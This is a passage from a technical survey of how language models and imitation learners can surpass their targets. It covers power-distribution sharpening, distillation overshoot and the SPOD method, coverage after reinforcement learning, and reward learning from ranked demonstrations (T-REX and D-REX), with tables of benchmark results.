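where $\delta$ is the average log-probability of correct responses minus that of wrong ones. For the problem with a 0.6 chance, $\delta$ is $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. For the other two it is $\log(0.1/0.9) = -2.20$. At first those two lose more than the first problem gains, but they have only 0.1 each to lose, so the average soon recovers. At very high $\alpha$, all that matters is whether the likeliest correct response beats the likeliest wrong one.

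No single $\alpha$ suits every problem. Among 20 competition mathematics problems, Xiao and colleagues found one that a small model solved most often at $\alpha = 16$ and another that it already solved every time at $\alpha = 2$. Their method adjusts $\alpha$ for each problem by checking whether the answers that many samples agree on are also the ones to which the model assigns high probability. They report that it consistently beats a fixed $\alpha$, although agreement is an unreliable sign of correctness if the model tends to repeat the same mistake.

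### Why a model's likeliest answer can be hard to reach

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that a model can improve using only its own probabilities because the gain comes from computation rather than new information. A model can easily score a response that is already written, but finding its highest-scoring response may require searching an enormous number of them. If the most likely response has a probability of 1%, the model will write it only about once in a hundred attempts, even if it is an excellent answer.

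In the worst case, any method that only samples and scores responses provably needs a number of samples that grows with the average of $1/P(y^*)$, where $y^*$ is the most likely response to a prompt. If $P(y^*)$ is usually around one in a thousand, sharpening takes on the order of a thousand samples per prompt. Sampling many responses to each prompt and fine-tuning the model on the most likely one comes close to this limit. Reinforcement learning can need far fewer samples if it deliberately explores and the set of possible models has a helpful structure.

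In experiments with seven general-purpose models, keeping the most likely of 50 responses beat plain sampling on every task tested. It beat greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, less consistently. Fine-tuning on the selected responses raised one small model's accuracy by 19% relative to greedy decoding on competition mathematics, but by less than 2% on school mathematics. Those figures come from the best checkpoint during training, so they somewhat overstate the gains. Sharpening also hurt performance in some cases, either because the model was too weak for its probabilities to be a useful guide or because the most likely responses were short ones that skipped the reasoning.

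### Sampling from the power distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, aim to sample whole responses from $\pi_\alpha$ without training. Lowering the temperature doesn't do this, because it sharpens each token separately. Suppose a model starts 40% of its responses by planning, which always leads to the same solution, and 60% by guessing, split equally among four guesses, so each guess has a probability of 0.15. At $\alpha = 2$, the power distribution gives planning a weight of $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and guessing a weight of $4 \times 0.15^2 = 0.09$, so 64% of responses start with planning. Token-by-token sharpening gives planning a weight of $0.4^2$ and guessing a weight of $0.6^2$, so only 31% do. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) illustrates this difference with a similar choice between guessing and planning.

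Karan and Du's sampler writes a block of text, picks a random point in the text so far, and rewrites everything after it. It then accepts or rejects the new version based on how likely the old and new versions are under the model, and repeats this several times before moving on to the next block. In their setup, this generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table gives some of their results at $\alpha = 4$, in percent correct. MATH500 is a set of competition mathematics problems, and HumanEval is a set of programming tasks. The last column shows results for the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

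| Model and test | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

These are large gains over plain sampling, but for Qwen on MATH500, low temperature alone accounts for 19 of the 25 points. The 60-point lead over reinforcement learning in the last row is weak evidence about sharpening, because the training had made that model worse at programming.

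Later work has reduced the computation needed at sampling time. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, found that the power distribution differs from the original mainly at a few points where the model is unsure how to continue, so their sampler concentrates its rewriting there. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, moved the computation into training by drawing power samples for 500 mathematics problems and fine-tuning the same model on them, without checking any answers. The model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 50.8% to 64.3% under plain sampling. At low temperature it reached 72.2%, close to the 71.4% that power sampling got from the original model. As a control, they also applied power sampling to a model with random weights. Its responses became more likely under that model, but every answer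 was still wrong.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, doubt that the power distribution itself explains the gains. They found that existing samplers don't approximate it closely with realistic amounts of compute and in practice just keep high-probability text. A cruder method that keeps the most probable partial responses every 64 tokens scored 70.0% on MATH500 with one base model, compared with 70.6% for a leading power sampler.

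They then trained models to match $\pi_4$ directly. With a model already tuned to follow instructions, this scored 78.4% on MATH500, the best of any method they tried, compared with 75.4% for low temperature. Training did worse than the sampler with Phi-3.5-mini, and it made the base model collapse into overly short answers. Each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1, so a short response can easily be more likely than a careful one, and raising the probabilities to the fourth power widens the gap. Samplers that only approximate the power distribution avoid this problem, which suggests that they work partly because they are inaccurate.

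### Sharpening before a vote

A vote counts answers, while sharpening acts on whole responses, and several responses can lead to the same answer. Suppose a model has three ways of reaching the correct answer, each with a probability of 12%, and one way of reaching a particular wrong answer, with a probability of 20%. The remaining 44% is spread thinly over hundreds of other wrong answers. The correct answer gets 36% of the samples and wins a vote easily. Sharpening with $\alpha = 3$ almost eliminates the scattered wrong answers, which raises the correct answer's share to 39% and the main wrong answer's share to 61%. A single sample is then slightly more likely to be correct, but a vote picks the wrong answer.

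In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) tested three models on three sets of problems and found that sharpening to $\alpha = 4$ before taking a majority vote lowered the score in seven of the nine combinations, by up to 18.5 percentage points. Pooling and sharpening can work against each other because a vote favours the answer that the most samples reach, by whatever route, while sharpening favours the most likely single response.

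### Does sharpening add coverage?

Sharpening only moves probability among responses that the target could already produce. One objection is that it improves the first attempt at the expense of later ones. The first target in the earlier table has a 10% chance on each of its two harder problems, so in 50 attempts it would almost certainly solve each at least once. After sharpening with $\alpha = 4$, its chance of doing so is below 1%, and if it always gives its most likely response, the chance is zero.

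Sharpening can also raise coverage. Suppose the correct response has a probability of 1% and 990 wrong responses have 0.1% each. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the correct response's probability rises to 3.1%, and the chance of finding it in 50 attempts rises from about 40% to 79%. On MATH500, Talwar and colleagues found that $\alpha = 1.5$ raised coverage when they allowed many attempts, but stronger sharpening lowered it. Karan and Du found that power sampling had better coverage than the base model for small numbers of attempts and the same coverage for large numbers.

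A similar dispute surrounds reinforcement learning with outcome rewards, which, unlike sharpening, uses information about which answers are correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared base models with their trained versions across several model families and training algorithms. It found that all the trained models' reasoning paths were already present in the base models, and that the trained models had lost the ability to solve some problems. If this holds generally, outcome rewards also mostly sharpen the base model's answers.

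On the other side, Tomihari and Sato cite ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues in which a model trained with prolonged reinforcement learning beat its base model even when both had many attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard training tends to stay within the base model's range. It argues that this happens because the model learns from its own attempts, so a problem it never solves gives the training nothing to reinforce. The paper proposes a curriculum that selects and orders the training problems so that the model can work up to the ones it can't yet solve.

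Some of this disagreement is about what it means for an answer to be "present" in a base model. A language model gives almost any text a nonzero probability, so with unlimited attempts it would solve nearly everything, and no training could add coverage. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts and training raises that to once in ten. In a test with 1,000 attempts, the base model has a 0.1% chance of solving it and the trained model is practically certain to. It seems reasonable to call that a new ability, and it counts as one under the curriculum paper's criterion, which is that the boundary has moved if previously unsolved problems become solvable with the same large number of attempts.

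By that criterion, the results on mild sharpening suggest that a model can gain a little coverage from its own probabilities alone. But this works only where the correct response, even if rare, is more likely than most of the wrong ones. When the model gives its mistakes higher probability than the correct response, sharpening makes the correct response even less likely, whereas an outcome reward can reinforce it as soon as the model samples it once.

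## Can a student overtake its teacher while learning to match it?

The cap argument applies to a student that has finished learning to match its teacher. Training usually stops before then, when the student combines some of its original behavior with some of the teacher's. If the original student was better than the teacher at one part of a task, the combination can outperform both the original student and the teacher.

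### Distillation overshoot

In *Beyond the Teacher*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) observed this in agents, language models that complete a task through a series of actions. One of their benchmarks was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it on a side table. The student, a small Gemma model, initially completed 16.5% of the test tasks, and the teacher, a larger Gemma model, completed 68.9%. During on-policy distillation, the student's success rate rose to 82.8% and then fell to 73.7% by the end of training. The researchers call this distillation overshoot.

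The pattern appeared in 9 of 11 runs, some of which used modified versions of on-policy distillation. The table gives success rates in percent for the unmodified version. WebShop is an online-shopping benchmark, and ScienceWorld consists of simulated science experiments.

| Student and benchmark | Teacher | Student at start | Peak | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ALFWorld | 68.9 | 16.5 | 82.8 | 73.7 |
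| Gemma, WebShop | 38.0 | 27.3 | 44.3 | 40.5 |
| Gemma, ScienceWorld | 61.1 | 22.6 | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| Qwen, ALFWorld | 80.0 | 11.6 | 86.1 | 80.7 |
| Qwen, WebShop | 34.1 | 7.9 | 44.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen, ScienceWorld | 42.4 | 6.1 | 44.4 | 41.3 |

In five of the six settings, the student scored higher than its teacher at some point. These leads are measured at the student's checkpoint with the best test score, so luck inflates them a little. Luck could explain Qwen's two-point lead on ScienceWorld's 180 test tasks, but it's very unlikely to explain Gemma's 14-point lead on ALFWorld's 274 tasks.

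These runs minimized forward KL on actions the student chose. Reverse KL gave the same pattern with Qwen on ALFWorld, where one run peaked at 84.7% and ended at 82.5%, and another peaked at 83.5% and ended at 77.0%.

### Repair and erosion

With forward KL, each update changes the student's raw score for a token in proportion to $q - p$, where $q$ is the teacher's probability for that token and $p$ is the student's. The score rises if the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does, and falls if the teacher gives it a lower one. The update does not depend on whether the action works. Training therefore improves the student's weak decisions, but it also makes the student's good choices less likely when the teacher gives them a lower probability than the student does.

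In one episode, the Qwen student had to heat an apple and put it on a side table. Its probability of going to the microwave rose from less than 0.0001 to 0.87 within 15 updates. Its probability of then heating the apple fell from 0.82 to 0.58, because the teacher's was only 0.076. If these were the only two decisions, the student's chance of success would have risen from almost zero to about 50%. If it had matched the teacher exactly, its chance would have been below 8%.

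The same thing happened across tasks. Between updates 11 and 15, 83% of the successful actions that the teacher strongly disfavoured lost at least half of their probability, yet Qwen's success rate rose from 52.1% to 86.1%. One reason is that making a successful action less likely often does little harm when the student has another way to finish the task. After its success rate peaked, the student kept improving on some tasks, but its losses on others were larger.

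The students' lead over their teachers came from tasks the teacher usually failed, and so did most of their later losses. At its peak, each student solved 57.4% of these tasks while still solving more than 93% of the tasks the teacher usually solved. By the end of training, success on the tasks the teacher usually failed had dropped to 30.9% for Qwen and 38.8% for Gemma.

To see whether erosion caused the losses, Zhong and colleagues examined the 25 tasks that Qwen solved at its peak but not at the end. For each task, they found the action whose probability had fallen most. In 92% of cases, the teacher disfavoured that action. This is weak evidence, because they selected the actions by how far their probability had fallen. A comparison with the tasks that Qwen kept solving is more informative. The probability typically fell 41-fold on the lost tasks and 7-fold on the others.

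### A model with two decisions

Zhong and colleagues also give a mathematical model in which an episode succeeds only if two decisions are both right. The student gets decision $i$ right with probability $p_i$ and the teacher with probability $q_i$, so their success rates are $p_1p_2$ and $q_1q_2$. Minimizing forward KL changes the student's probabilities at the rate

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = \lambda_i\, p_i(1-p_i)(q_i - p_i),$$

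where $\lambda_i$ sets how quickly training affects that decision. Each probability moves steadily toward the teacher's and never crosses it.

Suppose the teacher is right 83% of the time on each decision, which gives it the Gemma teacher's success rate of 68.9%. The student starts at 0.99 on the first decision and 0.10 on the second, and training affects the second decision 40 times as quickly ($\lambda_1 = 0.025$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$). Solving the equations gives these values:

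| Training time | First decision | Second decision | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 9.9% |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 68.9% |
| 49 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 82.0% |
| 770 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 74.7% |
| Limit | 0.83 | 0.83 | 68.9% |

The student passes its teacher at time 8 and peaks around time 49, when it has learned almost all of the teacher's skill on the second decision and has barely started to lose its own skill on the first. It can't do better than $0.99 \times 0.83 = 82.2\%$, the product of its own starting skill on the first decision and the teacher's skill on the second.

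Late in training, the gap between student and teacher on each decision shrinks exponentially at the rate $\lambda_i q_i(1-q_i)$. A student that starts above the teacher on the first decision but below it on the second and overall is certain to overshoot if this rate is higher for the second decision. In the example, the teacher is equally good at both decisions, so the condition is $\lambda_2 > \lambda_1$. If the rates were swapped, the student would fall to 0.83 on the first decision long before it recovered on the second, and it would approach 68.9% overall from below. A student that starts at or below the teacher's level on both decisions can never overshoot in this model.

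The matching loss keeps falling even after the success rate peaks and starts to decline, so a developer who watches only the loss can't tell when to stop. The rates in the example are illustrative, and it is unclear from the model why repair should be faster than erosion in a real network.

### Protecting successful actions

If erosion causes the decline, shielding good choices from the teacher should prevent it. Zhong and colleagues tested this with their method, Success-Preserving On-Policy Distillation (SPOD). When the student completes a task, SPOD drops the distillation loss for actions to which the teacher assigned a lower probability than the student did. Updates to other decisions can still make those actions less likely, so SPOD also adds a penalty whenever the probability of one falls below 0.5. The teacher supervises all other decisions as usual.

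With SPOD, the Qwen student finished at 91.0% on ALFWorld and the Gemma student at 88.9%, 11 and 20 points above their teachers. In all six settings, the final student beat the best checkpoint from ordinary distillation. Dropping the loss accounted for most of the gain on ALFWorld, where the students still reached 87.8% and 87.0% without the penalty. This experiment is better evidence for the erosion explanation than tracing lost actions after the fact, because it changes the suspected cause and the decline mostly disappears.

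The SPOD results also show that the two-decision model is incomplete. In that model, the student overtakes its teacher because of a strength it had from the start. But the actions that SPOD protected in Gemma had a median probability of 0.002 before training and 0.88 by the time SPOD protected them. The student mostly acquired these choices during training, even though the teacher gave them lower probabilities than the student eventually did. The two-decision model rules this out because it treats decisions as independent, whereas all of a language model's decisions depend on the same parameters. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this sharing in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*. When they updated a student on a single token, that token's probability nearly always moved in the direction set by its reward. In normal training, with many tokens per update, it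 did so only about half the time.

SPOD does not rely on matching alone, because it also needs to know which attempts succeeded. This breaks the premise that the learner gets information only from the target's behaviour. The teacher still contributes a lot. Reinforcement learning on the same success signal without a teacher got the Qwen student to 85.2% on ALFWorld and used about four times as much computing time. *RetireOPD* (2026) also combines the teacher's behaviour with information about success. It drops the teacher once the student has stopped getting closer to the teacher and has reached a set fraction of the teacher's success rate. Its students surpass their teachers on ALFWorld and WebShop.

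Making use of ordinary overshoot also requires success information, because someone has to choose the checkpoint. Zhong and colleagues tried stopping at the first dip in success on the training tasks. This stopped Gemma at its peak on ALFWorld, but it stopped Qwen at 79.8%, just below its teacher. No single stopping point would keep every gain, because Gemma peaked at update 15 on one family of tasks and at update 30 on others.

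*Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) protects some of the student's choices without checking any answers. The method compares a student that has had further training after pretraining with its pretrained version, to find which tokens the further training made more or less likely. It strengthens these changes where the teacher would push in the same direction and makes no update where the teacher would reverse them. On six mathematics benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter student scored above the 73.8% average of its 30-billion-parameter teacher. The extra information comes from the student's further training, so the method works only if that training taught it mostly good habits.

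### The student's ceiling and the teacher's

Other experiments find no overshoot. *Solving Without Stopping* distilled an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model into three smaller ones and compared their mathematics scores with two possible ceilings, the teacher's accuracy and the student's own coverage before distillation (measured over 32 or 48 attempts). The table gives average percentages over three benchmarks. Students either answered directly or reasoned at length first.

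| Student | One attempt, before | Many attempts, before | One attempt, after | Teacher, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, direct | 42.7 | 73.6 | 54.9 | 59.5 |
| 1.7B, direct | 29.4 | 64.6 | 44.0 | 59.5 |
| 0.6B, direct | 4.8 | 51.2 | 32.8 | 59.5 |
| 4B, reasoning | 53.2 | 76.8 | 65.1 | 85.7 |
| 1.7B, reasoning | 35.8 | 66.4 | 39.2 | 85.7 |
| 0.6B, reasoning | 23.8 | 59.1 | 29.4 | 85.7 |

In all 27 combinations of student, benchmark and training setup, the student's single-attempt accuracy after distillation was lower than its coverage before distillation, which is the share of problems it solved at least once in many attempts. For the first two students in the table, this provides little evidence about distillation. Their coverage was already higher than the teacher's accuracy, so even a perfect copy of the teacher would have stayed below it on average. The other four students are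 more informative, because a perfect copy of the teacher would have exceeded their original coverage, but they fell far short of it. Coverage also depends on the number of attempts, and would be much easier to exceed if it were measured with only two or three.

From largest to smallest, the students reached 92%, 74% and 55% of the teacher's accuracy when answering directly, and 76%, 46% and 34% when reasoning at length. Part of the gap in long reasoning arose because, early in training, the students began to reason until they hit the length limit. In a typical response of this kind, the teacher's probability of ending the reasoning never rose above about one in ten million, so the matching reward did not train the students to stop. The correct value already appeared somewhere in 21% to 30% of the unfinished responses that the researchers searched.

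A stronger model isn't necessarily a better teacher. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, the strongest of four teachers produced the worst student, which stayed near 2% on a mathematics competition throughout training. In *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation*, Ma (2026) compared teachers for competitive programming. Distilling from a copy of the student that had already improved through reinforcement learning raised the student's score from 7.10 to 13.55 out of 100. Distilling from either of two stronger teachers left the student below 4. A student can therefore end up far below its teacher because the two are too different for matching to work well.

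### When coverage moves

Coverage barely changed in most of the runs in *Solving Without Stopping*, but for the 4B student that reasoned at length, it rose from 40% to 70% on one competition. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, distilled students did better than the original model with few attempts, but the original had roughly caught up by 1,024 attempts.

Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, found larger changes in both directions. Distillation raised single-attempt accuracy in all eight student-teacher pairings. Coverage over the largest number of attempts rose by 7 to 18 percentage points on programming and factual questions, but fell in three of the four mathematics pairings. In one of those three, single-attempt accuracy on problems from one competition rose by 7.8 points, while coverage over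 1,024 attempts fell by 16.7 points.

Suppose training raises a student's chance of solving one problem from 50% to 70% and lowers its chance on a second from 1% to 0.5%. Its average accuracy rises from 25.5% to about 35%. In 100 attempts it will almost certainly solve the first problem either way, but its chance of solving the second at least once falls from 63% to 39%. Ge and colleagues prove that partial training can raise average accuracy while lowering coverage in this way, even if the teacher is better on every problem. Copying such a teacher exactly would raise coverage for any number of attempts, so the student would have better coverage if it finished training.

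### New skills and new facts

We can't tell from coverage on ordinary benchmarks whether a student has learned something new or has become better at using what it knew. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* separates the two with invented arithmetic. Each "fact" is a table that assigns a random digit to every pair of digits, so a model can't work out an entry it has never learned. The skill is to combine several lookups in a branching calculation, such as using the results of two separate lookups in a third. At first, the student knew 20 tables and could do lookups one after another, but it could hardly do branching calculations.

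One teacher had learned the branching skill using only tables its students already knew. After reverse-KL distillation from this teacher, the students solved 79% of problems with branching patterns that neither they nor the teacher had seen in training. Students distilled from an unchanged copy of themselves solved 0.7% of these problems. Another teacher had learned five new tables. Its students answered only 13% of single lookups in those tables correctly, and allowing 32 attempts per question raised that to 16%.

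Zhang and colleagues derived a formula that helps explain the difference. When the student samples a token to which it gives probability $p$, the resulting change in that probability is roughly proportional to

$$p(1-p)^2 \log\frac{q}{p},$$

where $q$ is again the teacher's probability. Suppose the teacher gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9. If the student gives it 0.3, the formula comes to 0.16. If the student gives it 0.001, the formula comes to 0.007, and the student samples that digit only once in a thousand attempts. A student that doesn't know a fact therefore gets almost no help from the teacher. In a branching calculation over familiar tables, each step is something the student already knows how to write.

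Forward KL avoids this problem because its updates depend on $q - p$, which is large whenever the teacher is confident and the student isn't. Switching to forward KL raised accuracy on the new tables from 11% to 54% in one model and from 33% to 94% in another. The lack of new knowledge is therefore a limitation of reverse KL that other matching rewards don't necessarily share.

The researchers found a similar contrast with real questions. A teacher that correctly answered 85% of questions about events in 2026 left its student at 10%, slightly below the student's starting score. A teacher that scored 44% in mathematics raised its student from 17% to 24%.

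### Teachers that get the answers wrong

If the student is learning how to reason, the teacher may not need to know the answers to the training problems. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (Yang, Tang et al., 2026) tested this by distilling on 7,000 math problems the teachers had solved and 7,000 they had failed, then measuring the students' average gains, in percentage points, on six other problem sets.

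| Student | Teacher | Gain, teacher solved all | Gain, teacher solved none |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | The same model after reinforcement learning | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | A larger model trained the same way as the student | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | A 4B model after reinforcement learning | 13.4 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | An 8B model without that training | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The results depended heavily on the choice of teacher but hardly at all on whether it had solved the training problems. "Solved none" is slightly too strong, because Yang and colleagues gave each teacher only one attempt per problem. With more attempts, the teacher could probably have solved many of the problems it failed.

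They argue that students learn, in part, where to keep several options open and where to commit to one. To test this, they built an artificial teacher from the R1-Distill student itself. It ranked the possible next tokens exactly as the student did, but its uncertainty at each point matched that of the teacher trained with reinforcement learning. Distilling from this artificial teacher for 100 steps raised the student's score by 2.2 points, compared with 4.8 points when distilling from the real teacher. Using the artificial teacher resembles sharpening with a separate temperature for each token, chosen by another model.

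Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, suggest that the teacher may be unnecessary. Without using a teacher, they equally penalized the 20% of tokens to which the student gave the lowest probability. The student improved about as much as under ordinary distillation. When they made the penalty larger at points where the student was more uncertain, the student scored 50% on a mathematics competition, compared with 35% under distillation.

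It seems more likely, though, that ordinary distillation combines sharpening with real transfer from the teacher. If distillation only discouraged unlikely tokens, it would be hard to explain why the same student gained 13 points from one teacher and almost nothing from another, or why students learned the branching skill only from teachers that had it. The balance between sharpening and transfer probably depends on how much the teacher can do that the student can't.

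### Higher scores and new abilities

Most of these gains are over the student's own starting checkpoint. The branching skill is the clearest example. Students that learned it began solving problems they had almost never solved before, but they didn't surpass their teacher.

Overshoot takes a student beyond its teacher in average score, but that doesn't mean the student can do anything the teacher can't. In the two-decision model, the teacher can get both decisions right, and the student just does so more often. In the experiments, the students at their peak solved some tasks that the teacher had never solved, but Zhong and colleagues ran only three evaluations per checkpoint. If the teacher also had three attempts at a task it solves 20% of the time, it would fail all three about half the time. Giving the teacher hundreds of attempts at those tasks would show whether the students had also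 gone beyond it in coverage.

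## How do rankings take a learner past its demonstrators?

A ranking of demonstrations shows the learner which differences between them are improvements, which the demonstrations alone don't show. Suppose a simulated robot makes three runs of 3, 5 and 8 metres. A learner that matches those runs will cover a little over 5 metres on average. If the runs are also ranked, with the 8-metre run best and the 3-metre run worst, the learner can infer that distance matters and try to go farther than 8 metres.

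### Knowing which features are good

The simplest information of this kind is a sign for each feature of the behaviour. In Syed and Schapire's setting, a designer knows that more speed and fewer collisions are better, other things being equal, but doesn't know how much each one matters. They treat learning as a game in which the apprentice picks a policy and an opponent then picks the feature weights that make it look worst compared with the expert. The weights can't be negative and must sum to 1. The value of the game is

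$$v^* = \max_{\psi} \min_{w} \left[ w \cdot \mu(\psi) - w \cdot \mu_E \right],$$

where $\mu(\psi)$ and $\mu_E$ are the feature totals of the apprentice and the expert, and $\psi$ can be a random mixture of policies. Syed and Schapire prove that the apprentice's return is at least the expert's return plus $v^*$, minus an error that shrinks with more demonstrations and more training.

The value $v^*$ is never negative, because the apprentice can always match the expert. It is positive if some mixture of policies has more of every good feature than the expert does. For example, suppose one policy beats the expert by 0.4 on speed but falls short by 0.2 on safety, and another beats the expert by 0.4 on safety but falls short by 0.2 on speed. Choosing between them with equal probability beats the expert by 0.1 on both features on average, so the apprentice is at least 0.1 ahead whatever the weights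 are. If the designer didn't know the signs, the opponent could also use negative weights, and any departure from the expert could count against the apprentice. Then $v^*$ would be zero and the algorithm would just mimic the expert.

Syed and Schapire tested this in a driving simulator. One expert drove at top speed without trying to avoid other cars and had 1.1 collisions per second. The apprentice also drove fast but had only 0.5. The theorem didn't guarantee this gain, since no policy could beat the expert on speed and the opponent could put all the weight on speed. Another expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The apprentice drove at medium speed and did neither. The algorithm found a policy with the same results with no expert to observe, so the signs explain all of the improvement over this second expert.

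### Fitting a reward to a ranking

Signs are useful only if somebody has already written down the right features. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) removes that requirement with a method called T-REX. Earlier methods for inferring a reward from demonstrations usually looked for one that made the demonstrations nearly optimal, which ties the learner to the demonstrator's level. T-REX looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations rank above others. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal but can't explain a ranking.

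A neural network gives each situation $s$ a reward $\hat r(s)$, and the predicted return $\hat J(\tau)$ of a run $\tau$ is the sum of these rewards. If run $j$ ranks above run $i$, the loss for that pair is

$$-\log \frac{e^{\hat J(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat J(\tau_i)} + e^{\hat J(\tau_j)}}.$$

If the predicted returns are 3 for the better run and 2 for the worse one, the fraction is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Widening the gap from 1 to 3 cuts the loss to 0.05. Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, so T-REX trains the network on thousands of pairs of short clips and labels the clip from the better run as the better one. Some of these labels are wrong, but the clips provide much more training data.

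Reinforcement learning then maximizes the learned reward. Unlike a matching reward, this reward stays fixed while the learner improves and doesn't penalize the learner for behaving differently from the demonstrator. If the network has learned to reward distance, running 20 metres gets a higher reward than running 8.

Brown and colleagues took their demonstrations from partly trained agents and ranked them by true return. The next table shows how far three simulated robots travelled. Each successive set contains better demonstrations. Adversarial imitation refers to Ho and Ermon's discriminator method.

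| Robot and demonstration set | Best demonstration | T-REX | Adversarial imitation | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 7.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 8.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 26.3 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
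| Ant, 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 182.2 |
| Ant, 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 182.2 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight settings, and on Hopper it twice came close to an agent trained on the true reward. Its reward also included a standard penalty for using too much force, but that penalty didn't produce forward movement by itself. Adversarial imitation also beat the best Hopper demonstration every time, which seems to violate the cap. A likely explanation is the survival bonus that Kostrikov and colleagues found in such rewards, since a hopper that stays upright longer also travels farther.

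On Atari video games, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games:

| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 686 | 1,332 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 39.8 | 84 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 627 | 800 | 32,346 | 0 |
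| Seaquest | 373 | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 333 | 600 | 1,033 | 370 |

The scores are averages over 30 games from the best of three training runs, so they are somewhat too high. The best demonstration is a more useful comparison than adversarial imitation, which does badly on Atari even with nearly perfect demonstrations. In Breakout and Enduro, the learner scores six or seven times as high as the best demonstration, a gap too large to explain by a lucky run.

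The largest gain, in Q*bert, is poor evidence that T-REX inferred what the demonstrator wanted. The learned reward was bad at predicting the scores of games played better than the demonstrations, and the agent won by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a tactic that no demonstration had shown. When trained on demonstrations from novice human players, T-REX beat the best demonstration in three of five games. It failed to do so in Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman, which, like Hero, involve mazes and several competing objectives.

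The ranking doesn't have to be perfect. On Hopper, performance held up until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. When crowd workers ranked the Atari demonstrations, their majority judgements were right for between 59% and 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. In another test, Brown and colleagues assumed that later runs by a learning agent were better than earlier ones. This worked about as well as true rankings in most settings. (A teacher model and its own earlier checkpoint can form a ranked pair in the same way.)

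### Making a ranking by adding noise

Many collections of demonstrations have no ranking, and their quality may vary too little for anyone to rank them. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, get around this by making worse demonstrations themselves. Their method, D-REX, has four steps:

1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrations by behavioural cloning.
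2. Run the clone with increasing amounts of noise, replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones.
3. Rank the runs by noise level, with the least noisy at the top, and fit a reward to that ranking as in T-REX.
4. Use reinforcement learning to maximize the reward.

If a robot covers less distance as its actions become more random, the fitted reward will increase with distance. If a feature is equally common at every noise level, the reward need not depend on it. The method assumes that the demonstrator is better than random and that more noise makes the clone worse.

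The table compares D-REX with the best demonstration, with adversarial imitation, and with an agent that simply gets +1 for every time step.

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | Adversarial imitation | +1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 | 2,700 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 973 | 85 | – |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,778 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 68.9 |
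| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 62.4 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −3.4 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 738 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 554 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 365 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks and beat adversarial imitation on seven. In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, an agent rewarded only for keeping the game going (+1 per timestep, last column) also beat the best demonstration. Enduro and Seaquest are much better evidence for D-REX, because an agent can stay alive indefinitely in those games by doing nothing, and the agent with the +1 reward scored 0 and 1.

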